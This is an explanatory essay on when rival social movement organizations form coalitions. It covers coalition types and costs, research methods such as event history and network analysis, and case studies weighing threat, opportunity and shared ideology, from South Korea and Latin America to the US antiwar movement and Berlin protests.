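# When rival movement organizations form coalitions

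## What a coalition is and how its causes are studied

Most social movements contain several formal organizations that campaign for the same goals, each with its own staff, supporters and budget. Sociologists call these movement organizations. In a coalition, organizations pool resources for a shared goal but remain separate. Sociologists and political scientists have tried since at least the 1960s to work out when coalitions form. The question is difficult because coalition partners are usually also competitors.

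Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, compare movement organizations to firms that sell similar products. Organizations with similar goals ought to cooperate, since a victory for one advances the cause of all. But they also ask the same sympathizers and foundations for money, and compete to be seen as having the best program, tactics and leaders. If one falters, the others can attract its donors, members and press coverage. But if it falters badly enough, the others may lose a vote they needed its help to win.

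The NAACP, a leading US civil rights organization, has both competed with other movement groups and helped them. Its legal arm, the Legal Defense Fund, became a separate body in 1957 under pressure from the tax authorities but kept the NAACP initials. For two decades donors confused the two and often sent gifts to the wrong one. By 1979, with money for civil rights work shrinking, the NAACP was trying to bar the Fund from raising money under the shared initials. Yet in the early 1960s the NAACP had strained its resources to defend members of another civil rights group, the Congress of Racial Equality, arrested during the Freedom Rides against segregated buses.

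How fiercely movement organizations compete depends partly on who funds them. Zald and McCarthy point out that many organizations ask little of their members, so people can join several. In the 1970s, about 30 percent of the members of Common Cause, a US group that campaigns for cleaner government, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. One group can therefore gain a member without the other losing one. When organizations seek grants from the same few foundations, a grant to one is much more likely to leave less money for the others.

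Political scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from this mix of motives. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025), a book on US advocacy groups, reports that some think coalitions are unlikely because an organization needs autonomy to survive, while others think they are advantageous because allies make a group more effective in a crowded field. Coalitions are common, so the first view cannot be right in general. It may still be right about some kinds of coalition, since the kinds differ a great deal.

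### From a signature to a merger

The least demanding kind of coalition is the sign-on letter, in which one or a few organizations draft a text and others add their names. This is a small event coalition, one that forms for a single protest, letter or vote and ends with it. Event coalitions can also be large. In 2022, about forty organizations campaigned together as Kansans for Constitutional Freedom to defeat a Kansas constitutional amendment that would have let state lawmakers ban abortion.

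Some organizations reunite repeatedly without building anything permanent. Dwidar's example is the Coalition Against Religious Discrimination, whose changing set of members reunited for a dozen initiatives from the late 1990s on. The founders of an enduring coalition, by contrast, intend it to last through many actions. It usually has a name and rules, and sometimes staff. The Campaign for Better Health Care, which dates from 1989, has its own staff and three hundred member organizations. In an umbrella campaign, many organizations work for one demand under a shared name and a steering body, as in the campaigns for treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons.

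Past this point the partners start to give up their independence. In a federation, as Zald and McCarthy use the word, members keep their identities but hand some decisions to a joint body. In a merger they become one organization, so the coalition ends. Mergers are rare because leaders care more about keeping their organizations alive than about efficiency, even in a movement where a dozen small groups duplicate each other's work. Zald and McCarthy add that staying separate may benefit the movement anyway, since a movement with many organizations tries out more tactics and is harder for the authorities to suppress. Proposals to merge tend to come up when a movement is in decline and a merger may be the only way to keep any viable organization going.

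In *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*, an article for the magazine Convergence, Dwidar estimates that about 45 percent of coalitions for social, racial and economic justice are at the loose end of this scale, as informal arrangements that come together once or a handful of times. Any such figure depends on the definition of "coalition". TREC's *Reference Material on Collaborations* (2021), a handout for activists, reserves the word for partners who plan and carry out a specific initiative together, and calls looser arrangements alliances and networks. Most academic researchers call all of these coalitions.

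Coalitions also differ in who the partners are. A within-movement coalition joins groups from the same movement, while a cross-movement coalition joins groups from different movements, such as the network of labor unions and environmental groups that lasted ten years in Wisconsin. A lobbying coalition consists of organizations that coordinate to influence a particular law or rule, and its members may have little else in common. In 2018, for example, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations jointly opposed a federal rule on the sale of gasoline with 15 percent ethanol.

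### What joining costs

The most visible burden of a coalition is the staff time it takes. Partners in a lasting coalition have to settle who belongs, who leads and how they will resolve disagreements, and then keep meeting. This work often falls to the people a group can least spare. WORC's *Build Your Own Organization First*, a guide for community organizers, advises that representing a group in a coalition is often a job for seasoned leaders.

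Joining a coalition also reduces an organization's autonomy. *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a research review by ORS Impact for a criminal justice funder, lists the loss of independent decisions and the need to compromise among the things a prospective member has to weigh. The weaker partner may have to compromise heavily. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, wanted above all their own rights and self-government. To win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they played down that demand and campaigned on pollution and economic exploitation.

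Having to share credit can also discourage groups from joining, because a group has a weaker story for its donors when it wins as one of forty than when it wins alone. According to WORC's guide for organizers, an organization's survival often depends on how much public credit it receives. The political scientist Marie Hojnacki included this concern in a model of the decision to join, in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). In her model, a group weighs how much it expects an alliance to improve its chances of success against its concern for a distinct identity.

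Coalition partners share blame as well as credit. There is less evidence about shared blame, but the experience of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggests how it could work. In the early 1970s the ACLU took up women's rights, abortion and opposition to the Vietnam War, and gained tens of thousands of members. When it later defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, membership renewals fell drastically. Zald and McCarthy attribute this to the newer members, who had joined for other causes. The ACLU was reacting to no partner's choice, since it took the case itself, but a coalition member can face the same reaction over a partner's decision.

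A group occasionally wants its identity blurred. In *Power to the Partner*, a draft of the later book's first chapter, Dwidar (2022) argues that some organizations use coalitions as cover for work on behalf of their most disadvantaged constituents, because donors and paying members tend to dismiss that work as narrow or controversial. When a coalition has many partners, each invests less and attracts less notice.

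Staff time and reputational risk do not always rise together as organizations commit more to joint work. Signing a letter may take only an hour of staff time, but the signature is fully public, so an organization that worries mainly about its reputation may find signing nearly as hard as joining a standing coalition.

### Five factors

In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) group sociological explanations of when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks under five factors.

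- Social ties: organizations team up more readily when their people already know each other, often through a broker, meaning a person or organization with ties to groups that lack ties to each other.
- Organizational structure: groups with several issues, professional leaders and a clear division of labor join more easily than groups with a single issue or groups that make every decision collectively.
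- Ideology and identity: cooperation is easier when ideological distance is small (that is, when two organizations differ little in their goals, their account of the problem and the tactics they accept) and when members share a collective identity, a sense of who "we" are and who is outside.
- Institutional environment: coalitions respond to political threats, which are changes that would make a group worse off if it did not act, and to political opportunities, which are changes that make success more likely if it does, as well as to the way government divides up issues.
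- Resources: scarcity makes pooling attractive and abundance makes it affordable, so researchers have found money and staff time pushing in both directions.

ORS Impact lists six factors, but mostly divides the same material differently. It separates sudden shocks from the general political climate, and key individuals from existing networks, and has no separate heading for organizational structure. The agreement is weak confirmation at best, because ORS Impact cites Van Dyke and Amos repeatedly and its staff used AI tools to find and summarize the articles before checking the summaries themselves.

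A list of factors also does not show how much each one matters, or whether one can make up for the lack of another. Researchers have mainly used three methods to learn more than they can from case histories.

### Three methods

*Discrete-time Event History Analysis* (Steele and Washbrook 2013) defines event history analysis as a family of methods for studying the length of time until some event occurs. Here the event is the formation of a coalition. In an invented example, a researcher follows one movement across many US states to learn whether a defeat in the legislature makes its organizations more likely to combine. The unit of analysis is the state-year, one state observed for one year. In 50 state-years that follow a defeat, 4 coalitions form, a rate of 8 percent. In the other 150, 6 coalitions form, a rate of 4 percent. The rate ratio is 8/4 = 2, so coalitions form twice as often after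 a defeat.

States where no coalition ever forms still contribute, because each year without one adds to the denominator. In *Event history*, an introduction for social scientists, Kuang recommends the method for groups in which some members have not experienced the event.

Even after a defeat, no coalition formed in 92 percent of state-years. The ratio of 2 is also uncertain because it rests on only ten coalitions. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 6.8, so the data are also consistent with defeats making no difference. Movement strength may also explain the ratio, since states with strong movements may have both more legislative fights to lose and more organizations available to combine. Researchers therefore usually put the state-years into a regression, which lets them compare states that are alike in other measured respects.

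Such a regression typically estimates an average effect for each factor. Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, is better suited when researchers suspect that causes work only in combination. For each case, the researcher records whether a few conditions were present and whether the outcome occurred. A condition is necessary if no coalition forms without it, and sufficient if a coalition forms whenever it is present.

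Suppose that eight pairs of organizations consider working together. Three pairs face a threat and share an ideology, and all three form coalitions. Of the other five, two face a threat but do not share an ideology, two share an ideology but face no threat, and one has neither. None of these five forms a coalition. In these data, a threat and a shared ideology are each necessary but not sufficient, and together they are sufficient. If a ninth pair shares an ideology, faces no threat, and forms a coalition after a foundation offers it a joint grant, then a threat is no longer necessary. Two combinations are now sufficient, shared ideology with a threat and shared ideology with a grant.

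The method has a real weakness because one extra case could overturn a conclusion. The results also depend heavily on where the researcher draws the line between a shared ideology and a divided one. The vocabulary is still useful, and Van Dyke and Amos use it to report a meta-analysis by McCammon and Van Dyke in which shared ideology was sometimes sufficient for a coalition to form.

Network analysis begins with a map that shows each organization as a point and each tie as a line between two points. The researcher has to decide what counts as a tie. Baldassarri and Diani (2007) distinguish transactions, in which organizations only exchange information and resources, from social bonds, which are deeper connections such as shared members. A cluster is a set of organizations with many ties to each other and few to others. For example, five unions might all work with each other, five environmental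 groups might do the same, and the only tie between the two clusters might run through a union that also campaigns on pollution. That union is a broker, and if it withdraws, no path connects the clusters.

A researcher can use such a map to check whether coalitions follow existing ties. The map has to predate the coalition, because coalitions also make and break ties. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008), for example, examines how a split between two leading antiwar coalitions changed the positions of other organizations in the network.

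### Coalitions that never formed

The main weakness of the evidence is that most studies start from an existing coalition and look backward for its causes. Because this leaves out failed attempts, it can make threats seem to bring organizations together when they don't. Suppose that 16 of 20 known coalitions followed a threat, but so did 64 of 80 failed attempts that left no record. Then 16 of 80 attempts under threat succeeded, and 4 of 20 attempts without one. Both rates are 20 percent, so the threat made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded.

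The problem affects claims about sufficiency most. A researcher who has only successful cases can check whether a condition was present in all of them, which helps show whether it is necessary. To find out whether it is sufficient, the researcher needs to look for cases where the condition was present but no coalition formed.

Failed coalitions are hard to find because even successful ones leave few records. US law requires individual lobbyists to file disclosure reports, but Dwidar explains in the 2022 draft that most coalitions form ad hoc and have no fixed or named membership. Dwidar therefore traced coalitions through the public comments that organizations sign together when a federal agency proposes a rule. The book draws on more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions, a very large sample for the field, which allows comparisons between groups that lobbied together and groups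 that lobbied alone. But organizations that discussed a joint comment and gave up left no joint signature, so they do not show up as failed coalitions.

A few researchers have sampled differently. Hojnacki compared groups that joined alliances with groups that worked alone on an issue. Shaffer, in *Coalition work among environmental groups*, surveyed leaders of environmental organizations, including those that did no coalition work, to see which kinds of groups take part. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied both failed and successful attempts to form coalitions. Coverage is also politically uneven. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, so much of what researchers believe about coalitions in general comes from progressive ones.

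It is also unclear what should count as a failure to form a coalition. Thousands of pairs of organizations never cooperate, and most never consider it. Van Dyke and Amos describe a strike by day care workers in Berlin that feminist organizations did not join because they were busy with other issues and no one in them had the connections to make the strikers' case. Their absence is easy to see because they were obvious partners for the strikers. Without such an event, researchers have little evidence to distinguish groups that negotiated for months and gave up from groups that never spoke.

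## The view that threats or opportunities bring rivals together

Two organizations can share a goal, know each other well and still work apart for years. Sociologists explaining why they finally join forces often look for a recent political change. The change may be a threat, such as a hostile bill, or an opportunity, such as the election of a sympathetic majority.

### The case for threat

A group can safely work alone as long as its position is secure. But if a new government threatens to take away something the group has, and the group is too weak to defend it alone, staying independent could mean losing it. Its rivals often face the same threat at the same time, so nobody has to persuade them that it is urgent.

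A threat may also ease competition for money. According to Van Dyke and Amos, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, who studied pro-choice coalitions, argued that supporters give more when they fear a loss. If donations are rising for every group, each has less reason to guard its own donors.

Groups with different goals can still agree on a common opponent. Van Dyke and Amos cite research showing that gay men and lesbians worked together far more once they faced both the AIDS epidemic and the rise of the Christian Right.

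Although a shared danger gives every group a reason to want a coalition, it doesn't always give each one a reason to join. If forty organizations are already fighting a bill, another will benefit from its defeat whether or not it helps.

### The case for opportunity

Joining a coalition is certain to take staff time and other resources early on, while most of the benefits come only if the coalition wins. A group that expects to lose anyway may do better to save those resources. On this view, groups join once the coalition has a realistic chance of winning.

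As a hypothetical example, suppose a group values a win at 100 and the burden of joining a coalition at 5. If joining would raise the chance of a win from 1 percent to 3 percent, the group would gain 2 on average, which is less than the burden, so it should stay out. If a friendly majority then takes office and joining would raise the chance from 40 percent to 60 percent, the group would gain 20 on average and should join.

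A threat instead raises the stakes. If a hostile bill raises them from 100 to 500, those 2 percentage points are worth 10, and joining makes sense even at poor odds. Threat and opportunity are therefore compatible explanations. Either can be enough if it is large, but no threat will bring in a group that thinks joining cannot affect the result. Good odds also won't bring in a group that could win just as easily alone, since it would have to share the credit and gain nothing in return.

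Staggenborg's point about donors applies to both threats and opportunities, because supporters give more when they fear a loss and when they see a chance of victory. Opportunities can also come from outside a country's own politics. Civil rights organizations in Northern Ireland found partners abroad in the late 1960s partly because movements in many other countries were already mobilizing.

Researchers have linked coalitions to threats more often than to opportunities. In one passage of their review, Van Dyke and Amos cite eleven studies that link coalitions to threats, three to opportunities and five to both. The count is weak evidence, partly because many researchers start from coalitions that formed, and partly because it depends on how each researcher used the words "threat" and "opportunity".

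### Deciding in advance what counts

Movements nearly always face some threat or opportunity, so a researcher who already knows that a coalition formed can usually find one shortly before it. The concept of threat is broad enough to allow this. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida 2019) applies it to struggles as different as local resistance to the police and the global climate movement.

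Some events are both threats and opportunities. Scholars of the labor coalitions against NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, argue that such agreements threaten workers in several countries at once and also give them a forum for their grievances. If unions form a coalition after such an agreement, both theories seem to be right. In *Contention in Context*, a collection that covers more than fifty revolutions and protest movements, Goodwin and Jasper object that researchers have often overemphasized political opportunities and have seldom seriously tested their role.

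One remedy is a measure that does not depend on what the movement later did. Van Dyke (2003), in *Protest Cycles and Party Politics*, used the party in office. Anyone can look up which party controlled the presidency, Congress or a state government in a given year. The chapter covers 2,496 student protests in the United States between 1930 and 1990, and treats Democratic officials as likely allies of left-wing students. Protest should therefore rise under Democrats if opportunity matters more, and under Republicans if threat does.

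Van Dyke suggests that the effect of allies and opponents depends on the office they hold. Allies in some positions may encourage protest, while powerful opponents sometimes provoke it. This is plausible, but it restores some of the flexibility that the measure removed. A researcher who can examine several offices and accept either result for each is likely to find support for something. The test would be harder to pass if researchers predicted beforehand which offices should matter and how.

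### Protest on American campuses

That chapter is about protest in general. In a companion article on coalitions, *Crossing movement boundaries*, Van Dyke (2003) applied event history analysis to 2,644 left-wing protests on US campuses over the same sixty years to find out what made students more likely to protest as a coalition. Van Dyke analyzed within-movement and cross-movement coalitions separately.

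Local threats led to coalitions within a movement, while threats to many constituencies led to coalitions across movements. For instance, a university that disciplined a few antiwar protesters would alarm other antiwar groups but give feminist groups little reason to act. A governor who attacked student protest as a whole would give both kinds of group a reason to act. Van Dyke and Amos cite the article as evidence that hostile officials, such as governors and presidents, bring organizations together.

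This is more informative than a general finding that threats matter because it predicts who should join whom, a pattern that is hard to produce by relabeling events afterwards. It also suggests that cross-movement coalitions depend more on how many kinds of people a threat affects than on how severe it is.

Threats, resources, and the presence of organizations that worked on several issues all influenced whether coalitions formed. Multi-issue organizations, such as Students for a Democratic Society, raised the rate of both kinds of coalition, so the effect of a threat may depend on whether a campus already had a group that could connect the others.

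The article provides little evidence about lasting coalitions, because its cases are single protests, and student groups can easily share a rally. Counts of joint protests are also hard to interpret in general. If a threat makes all kinds of protest more common, joint protests will become more common too, even if groups are no more inclined to cooperate than before. It would help to have a case in which the threat grew and protest declined.

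### Repression in South Korea

South Korea in the 1970s is such a case. Park Chung Hee, a general who had seized power in 1961, introduced a constitution in 1972 that made the presidency close to a legal dictatorship. In January 1974 he began to issue emergency decrees. The first banned criticism of the constitution, and by May 1975 they banned all criticism of the government. Protest fell sharply over the next two years.

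Chang (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Repression*, examined 1,845 protests from 1970 to 1979 and found 327 in which one social group declared solidarity with another, as when Christians supported striking workers. Such declarations occurred in 37 of 808 protests (about 5 percent) before 1974 and in 290 of 1,037 (28 percent) from 1974 on. After controlling for the state of the economy and the variety of groups protesting, Chang estimated that these alliances were 4.56 times as frequent under the decrees as before them.

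Comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the decrees from the effects of everything else that changed in 1974, so Chang also built a monthly index of repression. Each act by the authorities scored between 1 point (such as a spoken threat) and 4 points (violence or murder), and an arrest scored 3. Four people independently sorted the types of repression and disagreed about only three types. Chang then compared each month's alliances with the previous month's repression.

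One extra point on the index went with about 1 percent more alliances the next month. Chang estimates that twenty more incidents of arrest in a month, or 60 points, would nearly double the number of alliances in the next.

The result did not extend to extreme repression, such as violence, kidnapping and murder. When Chang analyzed these acts separately, their estimated effect was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Chang also points out that they were much rarer in South Korea than in El Salvador or Guatemala. The study therefore cannot show how state terror on that scale would affect alliances.

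The effect of the decrees looks less steady in the yearly figures than in the ratio of 4.56. Almost half of the alliances under the decrees, 137 of 290, came in 1974. From 1976 to 1979 there were on average 22 a year, fewer than the 27 in 1973, before the first decree. Alliances still made up a larger share of protests than in 1973 (19 percent against 13 percent), but only because other protests had declined more.

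Using declarations of solidarity as the measure may also build in part of the result, because when the police arrest students, other groups have somebody new to declare solidarity with. A declaration requires much less than a coalition, since groups don't have to pool anything. South Korean groups did not form significant formal coalitions until the mid to late 1980s. Chang argues that the declarations of the 1970s prepared the way for them. That may well be right, but ten years is long enough for other causes to have played a part.

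### Hostile employers

Strikes allow a different kind of test. Employers vary in how hard they fight strikes, and unions vary in how much outside help they get. A researcher who studies a sample of strikes rather than a sample of coalitions will therefore include many unions that fought alone.

In a 2012 article on strikes in the 1990s and 2000s, Dixon and Martin found that when employers refused to give way, unions attracted more allies, and those allies gave more help. According to Van Dyke and Amos, the allies included other unions, politicians, religious and civic groups and movement organizations, and the help included money and food. The finding about how much help allies gave is unusual, because most researchers record only whether a partner joined and not what it contributed.

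Dixon and Martin also found that unions rarely reached out to other social movements, despite great academic interest in such alliances. The two results are consistent, because a threat can make an alliance several times more likely and still leave it unlikely.

The simplest version of the threat argument has trouble explaining the allies. A stubborn employer endangers the strikers, and perhaps other unions in the same industry, but not the church that sends them food. The danger cannot have made it harder for the church to act alone. It probably made the strikers' need more obvious, or led the union to ask for help it would otherwise have done without. Dixon and Martin found that industrial unions in decline sought partners, as did the more activist unions that scholars usually write about. This finding fits the second possibility.

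### Austerity and elections in Latin America

In *Social Movement Partyism*, the sociologist Paul Almeida (2010) argues that threat and opportunity together helped produce alliances between movements and opposition parties in Latin America. He examines Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Uruguay. The economic threat came from governments with large foreign debts, which cut spending and subsidies and sold public services, usually under agreements with international lenders. The opportunity was democratization, which made it legal to organize and gave opposition parties a real chance of winning power.

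The order of events supports the argument. The first austerity programs, in the 1980s, set off protests across the region, but in most countries competitive elections were too new for movements and parties to have formed lasting ties. By the late 1990s, opposition parties needed voters, and movements needed partners with a national organization and seats in parliament. A second round of austerity then gave them a shared reason to cooperate.

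In Uruguay, for example, environmental groups, unions and neighborhood committees formed a commission against water privatization in October 2002, after the government promised the International Monetary Fund a larger role for private water companies. When the Frente Amplio, a left-wing opposition party, formally allied with the campaign in January 2003, the campaign had already collected 100,000 signatures and public opinion was visibly turning. In October 2004 voters rejected privatization in a referendum and, on the same day, elected the Frente Amplio's candidate president.

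El Salvador shows that austerity and elections together are not enough to produce a coalition. The civil war ended in 1992, and the former guerrillas of the FMLN became a legal party. When the government privatized telecommunications, pensions and electricity distribution in the mid-1990s, unions fought back but did not form a strong alliance with the FMLN, and they lost. Between 1999 and 2003, the party fully supported two long strikes against health care privatization, and the government suspended its plans.

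The FMLN had become the largest opposition party by 1997, and public opposition to health care privatization rose from 55 percent that year to 87 percent in early 2003. Both strikes also began in the months before parliamentary elections. This is close to the narrow form of the opportunity argument, in which a partner joins when it has good reason to expect a win.

The same calculation can lead a partner to leave. In 1997, Nicaragua's main opposition party, the FSLN, called off a general strike that its allied unions had threatened once it won concessions from the government. Movement activity declined after the party's leader made a pact with the president in 1999.

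Almeida and Chang disagree about repression. Almeida argues that groups form alliances more easily when repression eases, and notes that more than 40 percent of 281 campaigns against austerity between 1995 and 2001 involved at least two distinct groups. Without a figure for the years of dictatorship, this does not show that alliances became more common. Both could be right if repression makes groups more willing to support each other but less able to build anything together. That would explain why South Korean groups declared solidarity long before they formed coalitions.

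Another limitation is that alliances formed in all five countries. Almeida calls for comparisons with cases where they did not, and the closest case in the chapter is El Salvador in the mid-1990s. Some of the partners were also hardly rivals. In Bolivia, Evo Morales led both an opposition party and the country's largest coca farmers' unions, so an alliance between them needs much less explanation than one between organizations without a shared leader.

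### When the threat passes

If threats bring organizations together, coalitions should weaken when the threat goes away. The best-known test concerns the US movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009. During this period, Democrats controlled Congress and then also won the presidency. Heaney and Rojas also interviewed 40 movement leaders and attended smaller events, including planning meetings and lobby days.

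The antiwar movement shrank. Econlib (2011) quotes a Wall Street Journal summary of the research, which says the largest protest of the period drew over 100,000 people in January 2007, while protests in October 2009 drew hundreds. A University of Michigan release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), reports that Democrats also fell from 37 percent of participants in January 2009 to 19 percent in November, while members of third parties rose from 16 percent to 34 percent.

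Yet President Obama kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas attribute the decline to partisanship, arguing that many Democrats had joined the protests out of hostility to the Republicans and no longer felt threatened once their own party held power. Democrats with anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend. In their later book, *Party in the Street* (2015), Heaney and Rojas conclude that Democratic victories and dislike of President Bush did more to cause the collapse than changes in foreign policy did.

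As Democrats withdrew from the antiwar movement, its largest and broadest coalition, United for Peace and Justice, collapsed, and smaller, more radical coalitions took its place. United for Peace and Justice announced in February 2010 that it would become a network of its member organizations. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a similar break between the movement and pro-Democratic organizations such as MoveOn.

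The antiwar movement's collapse is hard to reconcile with the argument from opportunity. A party whose supporters had filled the marches now controlled the government, so antiwar groups should have had their best chance in years to influence policy. The collapse also complicates the argument from threat, because the wars still threatened what the movement wanted. Heaney and Rojas can explain it only by what activists perceived as threatening. Perceptions are harder to specify in advance than the party in office, although surveys here recorded attitudes during the decline rather than years later.

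The departure of Democrats also cannot account directly for the whole decline. According to the Wall Street Journal summary, Democrats made up about half of protesters at the start of the period. If half of a crowd of 100,000 stays home, 50,000 people are left, not a few hundred, so most of the others must have stopped coming too. Heaney and Rojas argue that the movement lost its critical mass, and they list the loss of brokers as one mechanism of the decline. Money also ran out. These indirect effects are plausible, but surveys at protests are a poor way to measure them because they miss people who stayed home.

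Coalitions can also break up while the threat continues. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* examines the split between United for Peace and Justice and an earlier partner, ANSWER, a more radical coalition. According to Inside Higher Ed, the two mobilized together at various points between 2003 and 2005, then fell out while Bush was still president and the Iraq war was still going on. United for Peace and Justice wanted to concentrate on the war, while ANSWER wanted to protest against many other things as well.

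More recent research supports the partisan mechanism for individuals. Dolan (2025), in UConn Today's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States*, reports on work by the political scientist Seth Warner, who drew on three large survey-based studies from 2014 to 2022. Warner found that feeling anger or threat toward the other party drives Americans to protest more than identifying with their own party does. He gives the No Kings protest of June 2025 as an example, since dislike of Donald Trump united the participants.

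The war with Iran, which Trump began in February 2026, should then have revived the antiwar coalition. A Republican was president again, and only 41 percent of Americans supported the war at the start. By May, support had fallen to 36 percent. But Rojas (2026), in *How anti-war movements rise, fade, and endure*, found that protest was still muted in late June. Rojas suggests that people hesitate to criticize even unpopular wars, especially early on. That does not explain why huge crowds marched against the Iraq war in February 2003, before it began.

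Rojas advises future peace movements to recruit supporters from every major party. Such a movement might well survive a change of president. But it could not rely on hostility to one party, which, according to Heaney and Rojas's evidence, brought many Democrats to the marches.

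## The view that shared ideology and identity decide

Groups that oppose the same government often want different things from it. Many sociologists therefore think ideology and collective identity decide which groups work together. On this view, a crisis may make every group want allies, but each will look for them among groups it already agrees with.

### Why agreement might be decisive

Partners in a joint march have to agree on a demand, a slogan, a list of speakers, and whether marchers may fight the police. If one partner can't accept the others' choice on even one of these, it has a reason to stay away. Groups that think alike can settle most of these questions quickly, so ideological distance makes a coalition harder to organize as well as less attractive.

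Leaders also have to keep their members. People who joined a group for its principles may quit if it shares a platform with a partner they object to, and the ACLU's loss of members after Skokie suggests how damaging that could be. Van Dyke and Amos cite research by Kleidman and Rochon on national coalitions, whose member organizations can struggle to satisfy both their partners and their own local members.

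Collective identity matters too, because activists define who they are partly by whom they exclude. Gamson's *Messages of Exclusion* examines two expulsions from sex and gender movements in the early 1990s. In one, the International Lesbian and Gay Association expelled the North American Man/Boy Love Association, which campaigned against age-of-consent laws. An association that expels a member group to show whom it represents is also likely to be careful in choosing coalition partners.

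Van Dyke and Amos cite twelve studies in which consistent ideologies helped coalitions form and ten in which collective identity did. But "ideology" covers several kinds of belief, and some obstruct cooperation much more than others.

### Three barriers

Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, complain that scholars often conflate different forms of conflict within movements. The same thing happens with ideological distance, which can consist of any of three barriers:

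- Different goals: the groups want different things.
- Different accounts of the problem: the groups have similar goals but disagree about what is wrong, what causes it or who is to blame, as AI safety and AI ethics groups often do about the dangers of AI.
- Different ideas of what activism is: the groups disagree about who should act, on whose behalf and by what methods. Booker T. Washington and W.E.B. Du Bois both wanted progress for Black Americans, but Washington advocated gradualism and Du Bois wanted to press for full civil rights at once.

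Conflicting goals are an obvious barrier to a coalition, as with groups for and against gay rights. More often, the goals are merely different. The feminist organizations that stayed out of the Berlin day care strike, for instance, did not oppose the strikers. Differences are easier to overcome than conflicts, because someone may be able to persuade a group that another group's cause is also its own.

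### One leaflet for 133 groups

Organizers in West Berlin tried this kind of persuasion on a large scale in the late 1980s. *Mesomobilization Contexts* (Gerhards and Rucht, 1991) describes two of the organizers' campaigns. In 1987 about 50,000 people marched against a visit by US President Ronald Reagan, and 140 groups signed the call to march. In 1988 about 80,000 marched against a congress of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and 133 groups signed the call. The signers included Christians, orthodox Marxists, trade unionists, lesbian groups and neighborhood associations.

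For each march, a few organizers drafted a two-page leaflet and asked other groups to sign it. Gerhards and Rucht read each leaflet as a "master frame", a general account of a problem and its causes that many groups can share. In 1988, the drafters argued that the world economic order exploits poor countries and that the IMF and the World Bank are its agents. They blamed this order for Third World debt, hunger, environmental destruction, arms exports, the special burdens on women, and unemployment in rich countries.

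Individual groups used their own leaflets to link this account to their concerns, a step known as frame bridging. Environmental groups wrote about rain forests that World Bank projects were destroying. Unions argued that indebted countries import less, which reduces employment in the countries that export to them. Neighborhood groups objected to the traffic controls and police cordons they expected during the congress. This last complaint would have applied to almost any important visitor, so the link to the shared account can evidently be quite weak.

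The leaflets show how groups justified taking part, but not whether the frame persuaded them to join. Gerhards and Rucht expect a broader frame to mobilize more groups, and the 1988 frame was broader than the 1987 frame against Reagan. Yet of the 133 groups that signed in 1988, 111 were from Berlin, compared with 140 local groups the year before. Environmental damage was prominent in the 1988 frame and absent from the earlier one, but the number of Berlin ecological and antinuclear groups that signed fell from six to five, out of more than seventy in the city. Gerhards and Rucht point out that the IMF was a less familiar target than Reagan, so a narrower frame might have mobilized even fewer groups.

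Closeness of goals better predicts which groups signed. About 79 percent of Berlin's peace groups signed the call against Reagan, and about 57 percent of its Third World groups signed the one against the IMF. Only 47 groups signed both. The frame may have helped draw in groups whose goals were less close to each campaign's, but delegates from some forty groups had also been meeting for years, and those groups might have worked together anyway.

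### Who may act for whom

Agreeing on the problem doesn't help much if the partners disagree about who should act on it. In *Separate Roads to Feminism*, Roth (2004) examines why Black, Chicana (Mexican American) and white feminists in the United States mostly formed separate organizations in the 1960s and 1970s. Roth attributes this partly to an ethos of "organizing one's own", the belief that activism is authentic only when people organize within their own community. A 2010 study by Roth, cited by Van Dyke and Amos, found that this belief kept many women's organizations from forming coalitions across racial and ethnic lines in the early 1970s. People who hold it can see an outside offer of help as an intrusion, even if both sides have the same demands.

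In the chapter *Organizing One's Own*, Roth argues that these groups were not bound to stay apart. Feminists of different races met and exchanged ideas, and Black women were among the leaders of the National Organization for Women (NOW). Roth accepts that white feminists' racism was real, but argues that treating it as the whole explanation would ignore the choices that feminists of color made.

Still, it is hard to say how much the ethos mattered by itself. White feminists had more money and education on average. Men in the Black and Chicano movements accused feminists of dividing the community, so women who worked with white groups risked looking disloyal. These conditions favored separate organizations, and some of them probably made the ethos more appealing.

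Van Dyke and Amos describe a 1995 article in which the sociologist Paul Lichterman reports on an environmental group that was unwilling to join a coalition even though it shared the coalition's goals and multicultural values. Unlike the coalition, the group's members saw activism as an individual project rather than something a community does together.

This individualism can also help people cooperate. In *The Search for Political Community*, a 1996 book based on fieldwork with several environmental groups, Lichterman argues that a shared respect for individual inspiration can let activists with diverse political backgrounds work together. The two findings are compatible if personal commitment helps individuals cooperate but hinders agreements between organizations. A coalition usually needs delegates who can make commitments for their groups, and a group whose members each follow their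 own conscience may not be able to send one.

### Different reasons for the same law

The best-known counterexample to the ideological view is the American campaign for pure food, which began around 1880 and led to the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Haydu (2012), in *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, found that its supporters defined the problem quite differently. Van Dyke and Amos summarize three of these definitions. The Farmers' Alliance in the West saw adulterated food as a threat from big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League argued that women had to act because they were responsible for protecting the household.

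Haydu argues that this variety broadened the coalition. Temperance women and farmers who feared Eastern business could campaign for the same cause without agreeing about drink or big business. Women's groups also framed the issue in terms of motherhood, which attracted new supporters and added new tactics.

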